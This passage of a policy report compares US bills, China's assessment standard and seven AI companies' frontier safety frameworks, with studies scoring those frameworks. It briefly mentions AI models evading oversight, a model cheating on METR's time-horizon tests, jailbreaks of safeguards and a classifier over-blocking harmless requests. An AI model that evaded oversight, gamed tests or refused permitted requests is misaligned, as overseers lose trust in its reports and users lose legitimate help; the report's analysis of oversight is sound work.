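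Sexton suggests that either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the vetting. CAISI could use classified information and would fit easily beside the office that runs export controls, but a president could pressure it. Private verifiers would be more independent of the White House, but they may approve models without real scrutiny if developers pay them. Either way, he wants CAISI to have at least $100 million a year, many times what it gets now.

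The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that is already running after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system offered to others only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new model during its first months on sale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

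Neither bill had become law by late November. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any laws uncertain with a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### China's written pass marks

Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment and a filing before the public release of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, the provider assesses its service and files with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Although this is formally a filing, in practice it works much like a licence because a covered service can't lawfully launch without it.

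The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets out how to do the assessment. Following it is formally optional, although a provider that ignored it would have trouble persuading the regulator. It contains something the American reviews lacked, which is numbers that a developer can check before it applies:

| What the provider checks | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
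|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The limit in the last row prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything near a sensitive subject. No American official set such a limit for Fable 5, whose new classifier satisfied the government partly by blocking a larger number of harmless requests.

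A test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions can quite reliably distinguish a model slightly below the 90% pass mark from one slightly above it, as long as the questions resemble what users ask. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing, whereas a model at 92% would pass about 99% of the time.

The standard mostly measures whether a model says forbidden things. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. A model could pass on all 31 risks and still be able to break into a company's network, because none of them covers that ability.

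The pass marks are also much better suited to offensive or illegal text than to weapons. A service can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are unacceptable, which would be far too lax for help with a pathogen. Pass marks for dangerous abilities would have to be based on harder tests, such as the expert attacks that Northgate's filter had to withstand. Like the American bill, the Chinese rule is tied to release, so it doesn't cover research or internal use if the developer offers no service to the public in China.

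### A veto and who should hold it

Private reviewers can't stop a release, and even a verifier under the FRONTIER Act could only refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary. Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it. If a developer might ignore a serious warning, someone outside the company needs the power to block the release, and only a government can grant that power.

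The argument for the NSA is that it knows cyberattacks well and can compare a model with secret intelligence. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it. But the Fable case shows the risk of leaving a decision to people who haven't tested the model. According to Sexton, Amazon's warning went to officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations of the model. People who had spent weeks attacking its safeguards would have been better placed to judge how much one more jailbreak mattered.

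The government has also become more secretive as it has used more power. De Mooy notes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If a government reviewer publishes nothing, outsiders won't know whether it has blocked a safe model or approved a dangerous one.

Secrecy also makes political misuse harder to rule out, because there is no published standard against which to check the government's decisions. Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 the same way, given that Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War. The limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks later counts somewhat against the idea that the government was singling out Anthropic, though OpenAI got a phased launch rather than a shutdown like Anthropic's.

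Publishing the standard wouldn't be enough, because China's standard is public and requires political loyalty. A safer law would limit the grounds for blocking a model to a few severe dangers and let developers challenge the decision in court. It would also separate testing from the power to stop a release. CAISI or private evaluators could test the model and publish what they safely can, and an official who blocks the model, or allows its release against their advice, would have to give reasons.

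## How company frameworks compare with the proposals

Until a law lets someone outside the company block a release, the company's own framework is the main written standard that a model has to meet. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have been tested the most in public. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon also have frameworks, which differ more than their similar titles suggest.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

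Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, uses Critical Capability Levels as its main thresholds. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody added safeguards. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. The new version adds lower Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of these covers models that understand their situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

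Before a new model's first external release, Google DeepMind staff test how close it is to each critical level. They also set alert thresholds slightly below these levels, to warn them that a later version might cross a critical level before the next full test. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before release. The company doesn't name this body or say who belongs to it.

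For misuse risks, these steps apply only to external releases, because the company considers background checks and access limits enough to manage the risk from its own staff. For models that could automate AI research, the steps also apply to "high-risk" internal uses, which is an advantage over a rule that begins at launch. But the framework requires the full test only before an external release, so a model used only inside the company might not get the test that would show it needs these steps.

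One of Google DeepMind's research thresholds depends on whether AI use has "substantially" accelerated progress from historical rates, but the company does not give a number. Anthropic's equivalent specifies a doubling, though even that is hard to measure. Google DeepMind's higher research threshold is clearer. A model reaches it when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

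METR's example framework requires RAND's security level 3 before a model becomes dangerous in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind recommends only "level 2+", which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It argues that society could adapt to a stolen cyber model, and that stronger security would slow innovation. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends, for instance if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

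### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from 7 April 2026, starts with a list of disasters Meta wants to prevent, rather than with model abilities. Meta works out scenarios that could lead to those disasters, then tests whether a model could contribute to a scenario. In one cyber scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find.

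Meta tests for cyber risk in two stages. It begins with simple hacking challenges, giving the model ten tries at each. If the model succeeds on at least 75% of the challenges in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and won't deploy it until harder tests are complete. The model keeps the High rating if, for example, it breaks into a realistic company network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. An outsider with access to the model could repeat both stages, but many company thresholds can't be checked this way.

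Some of Meta's other numbers are measurable but too lenient to give much protection. Its example of an acceptable result for biological weapons is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of jailbroken requests. Meta says it may require more from more capable models.

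At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to deploy a model. With each release, the company publishes a report explaining the decision. Meta calls its new framework "more rigorous" than the old one in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The changes listed in its change log are more mixed. Meta now counts a model as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a disaster, whereas before the model generally had to "uniquely enable" one, so more models should qualify. But the prescribed response to a Critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

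Meta's old and new texts differ less in practice than their labels suggest. The METR comparison quotes the old text, under which Meta would stop development only if it couldn't reduce the risk. Under the new text, Meta may continue only once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate. The clause on protecting the weights of a Critical model is more worrying, because it applies only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The rule for High models has no such exception, so Meta has more freedom to limit protection for the models whose theft would do the most damage.

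### Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has the best testing schedule of the seven. Microsoft screens its most advanced models during and after pretraining, after later training, before deployment, and at least every six months after that. It also screens other companies' models that it has heavily retrained. Models that do well on general tests of reasoning, software engineering and similar skills get a deeper assessment of dangerous abilities. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until its safeguards are adequate.

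xAI has published three texts in less than a year. In August 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) described numerical thresholds that the company "may utilize". On 31 December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced it, and among the standards it cited were the Frontier Model Forum's best practices. The corresponding passage of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, no longer cites them. Much of the new text follows the European Code of Practice, whose safety chapter xAI has signed.

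Under the June text, xAI promises to develop, sell or use a model only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. But the section on accepting risk refers to risk tiers without defining them. The section on incidents is also weak. xAI says only that it "may" shut a system down, even if it has determined that running the system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk.

According to METR, Amazon's framework sets critical thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. When a model crosses one, the development team applies "appropriate safeguards". The framework includes conditions for halting deployment but, unlike most other companies' frameworks, none for halting development.

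### The seven frameworks, part by part

The table sorts the companies' commitments by how firm they are. Amazon's entries come from METR's December 2025 comparison, and the others come from frameworks dated between April 2025 and July 2026. A company is missing from a row if its position on that point is unclear.

| Component | Promised | Conditional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that includes training | Microsoft, Meta | Google DeepMind and xAI ("as appropriate"), OpenAI (dangerous models), Anthropic (the riskiest internal models) | – |
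| Risk models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | – | – |
| Capability thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | xAI (undefined risk tiers) | – |
| Tests during training | Microsoft | Google DeepMind ("various checkpoints"), Meta ("typically" near the end), xAI ("appropriate trigger points") | – |
| Rules for internal use | – | OpenAI (cyber risks and Critical models), Google DeepMind (high-risk uses), Meta (depending on risk level), Anthropic (a published analysis within 30 days) | – |
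| Security of the weights | OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Amazon | Google DeepMind (or whatever it judges adequate), Meta ("commercially practicable" for Critical models), Anthropic (highest levels only as a standard for all developers) | – |
| Safeguards named in advance | Anthropic (for known weapons) | OpenAI (High only), Google DeepMind (may choose them later), Meta ("adaptive"), xAI ("as appropriate") | – |
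| Named decision-maker | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | – | Google DeepMind |
| Checks after release | Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI | Google DeepMind and Meta ("may" reassess) | – |
| Incident reports to outsiders | – | Google DeepMind ("aim to share"), Meta and Microsoft ("as appropriate"), xAI (where the law requires) | – |
| A way for staff to report broken rules | OpenAI, Meta (still in development) | – | Google DeepMind |
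| Outside review | Anthropic (yearly, of procedure) | OpenAI ("when available and feasible"), Google DeepMind ("where required or appropriate"), Meta ("where appropriate"), Microsoft ("appropriate to the risk profile") | – |
| Halting development | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Anthropic (narrow cases), Google DeepMind (inadequate security) | Amazon |
| Public log of changes | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft | – | – |

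Most companies promise to look for dangers in their models, but they are much vaguer about who outside the company will also check and what they will tell outsiders when something goes wrong. Only Anthropic commits to regular outside review, and that review covers procedure rather than the evidence of safety.

Some companies' conditional promises of outside review are weaker than Microsoft's. At Microsoft, the experts who decide whether to involve outsiders are independent of the model's builders, who have the most to lose from a bad result. But those experts are still Microsoft employees, and the outsiders might do no more than review Microsoft's own tests.

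Anthropic and OpenAI now admit embedded evaluators, which is more than their frameworks require. A framework that understates what a company does is better than one that exaggerates it, but either company could end these arrangements without breaking its framework.

### Scoring the documents

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI carried out the most detailed study of the frameworks, assessing all twelve companies that had published one after promising to at the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework didn't mention the subject, to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we may consider" earned less than one worded "we will". Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked that they were consistent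 between companies.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The percentages are relative to an ideal based on industries that have managed deadly risks for decades, so they shouldn't be read like exam marks.

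A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, triple the median. This gap was widest in governance, where the best commitments together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk.

G42 ranks third. Its framework sets thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, and the company scored 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic. The ranking needs some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the paper discloses, and a company advised by the people who score the frameworks will naturally know what they are looking for. This doesn't make the score wrong, and the scorers published their reasons for all 780 individual scores so that readers can check them.

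Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is still the version of April 2025. Some of the changes weaken the frameworks and others strengthen them. Anthropic's score might well fall, because the version scored, 2.2, still contained a pledge to hold back dangerous models, which the company has since dropped. The study found that no company had committed to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk, but Microsoft now describes one, which includes open-ended attacks on its models and a review of past incidents. Meta has added loss of control to the risks it covers and holds workshops to look for new kinds of disaster.

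The result can also depend on which document a researcher scores. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's main policy instead of its legal compliance framework because the main policy is more comprehensive. OpenAI also has two such documents. It says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, but its legal compliance document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't track as separate categories. Scoring either document alone would therefore miss part of what OpenAI has promised.

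### Comparing promises with conduct

Even a good framework does little if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI. The company released Grok 4 without a model card (the document that usually reports a model's test results), although it had committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's cyber scores also exceeded thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework. The final version, published in August 2025, a month after the model, no longer contained those thresholds.

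Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked more systematically for evidence of what companies did. Sixteen companies had made eight commitments to the Biden administration on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public statements up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had kept them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Apple had signed in July 2024, a year after the first group, so it had much less time to show results.

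The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. A zero meant that the researchers found too little public evidence of protection, which doesn't prove that the weights were unprotected. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, and some of the sixteen do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and recommend that companies making such promises publish a report six months later on what they have done. For weight security, a confidential inspection with a published verdict would probably work better, since publishing the details would help thieves.

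The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is newer and broader, and grades companies on their safety practices as well as their documents. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade and led five of the six areas. OpenAI led the other, risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Mistral came last even though it has signed the whole European Code, which suggests that signing a good standard doesn't guarantee good practice, or at least not practice that outsiders can see.

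### Do the scores reward good writing?

Critics could object that these rankings assess what companies write rather than what they do. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, while one with strong safety teams and a short, vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this. They check whether a framework sets thresholds, for instance, but not whether the thresholds are low enough to catch a dangerous model. A company could also score well for promising outside audits and then choose an auditor without the skill or independence to do them properly.

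The rankings give the objection some support. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study because its framework had more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A framework score is therefore not a reliable guide to which company is safer to work with or buy from.

A framework exists partly so that people outside the company can predict what it will do and notice when it does something else. A vague framework doesn't let them do this, however good the company's private practice is. A low score is therefore fair criticism of the document, even where it would be unfair to the staff. The leading companies also tend to do well under all three methods, with Anthropic first in two and OpenAI first in the other. This suggests that companies with good documents often behave well too, but the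 evidence is weaker than it looks because transparency improves a company's score in each study.

None of the studies can establish whether a safeguard works. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company that does more than it promises from one that does less. Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, had a gap in its weapons classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

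### Flexible wording and immature science

The companies defend their vague wording by saying that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. Google DeepMind writes that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its judgements will often be partly subjective. Microsoft prefers to state thresholds in words rather than numbers because worded thresholds adapt better to different models. Meta doesn't commit to a fixed set of tests because it expects to need new ones.

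This defence is quite strong for measurements. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, so a company that had tied a release to that number might have been bound by a scoring choice. Fixed numbers also go out of date. Meta begins deeper tests for loss of control when a model can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours, a threshold the strongest models have probably passed. That does little harm because the number only triggers more testing, but an outdated limit on releases could block safe models or let dangerous ones through.

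The defence that the science is immature doesn't explain the wording on outside review. A company needs no new science to name the person who decides, say when an outsider will examine the evidence, or publish its reasons for ignoring advice. In SaferAI's results, the best commitments combined would score only 39% in risk analysis, where the science is immature, but 75% in governance, so companies have already found workable governance wording that most of their competitors haven't adopted.

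Google DeepMind also argues that some protections do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This is reasonable for protections against the theft of weights, because a thief who can steal a rival's equally capable model doesn't need Google's. It is much less convincing for outside review, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one company's model makes that model safer whether or not anyone reviews the others.

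A company that wants to stay flexible could make outside review the default and publish its reasons each time it skips or narrows a review. It could still release a minor update quickly, or go ahead when no qualified reviewer was available, and its board, customers and regulators could question the reasons it gave. If its framework promises review only "where appropriate", the company can decide against one without leaving them any record to question.
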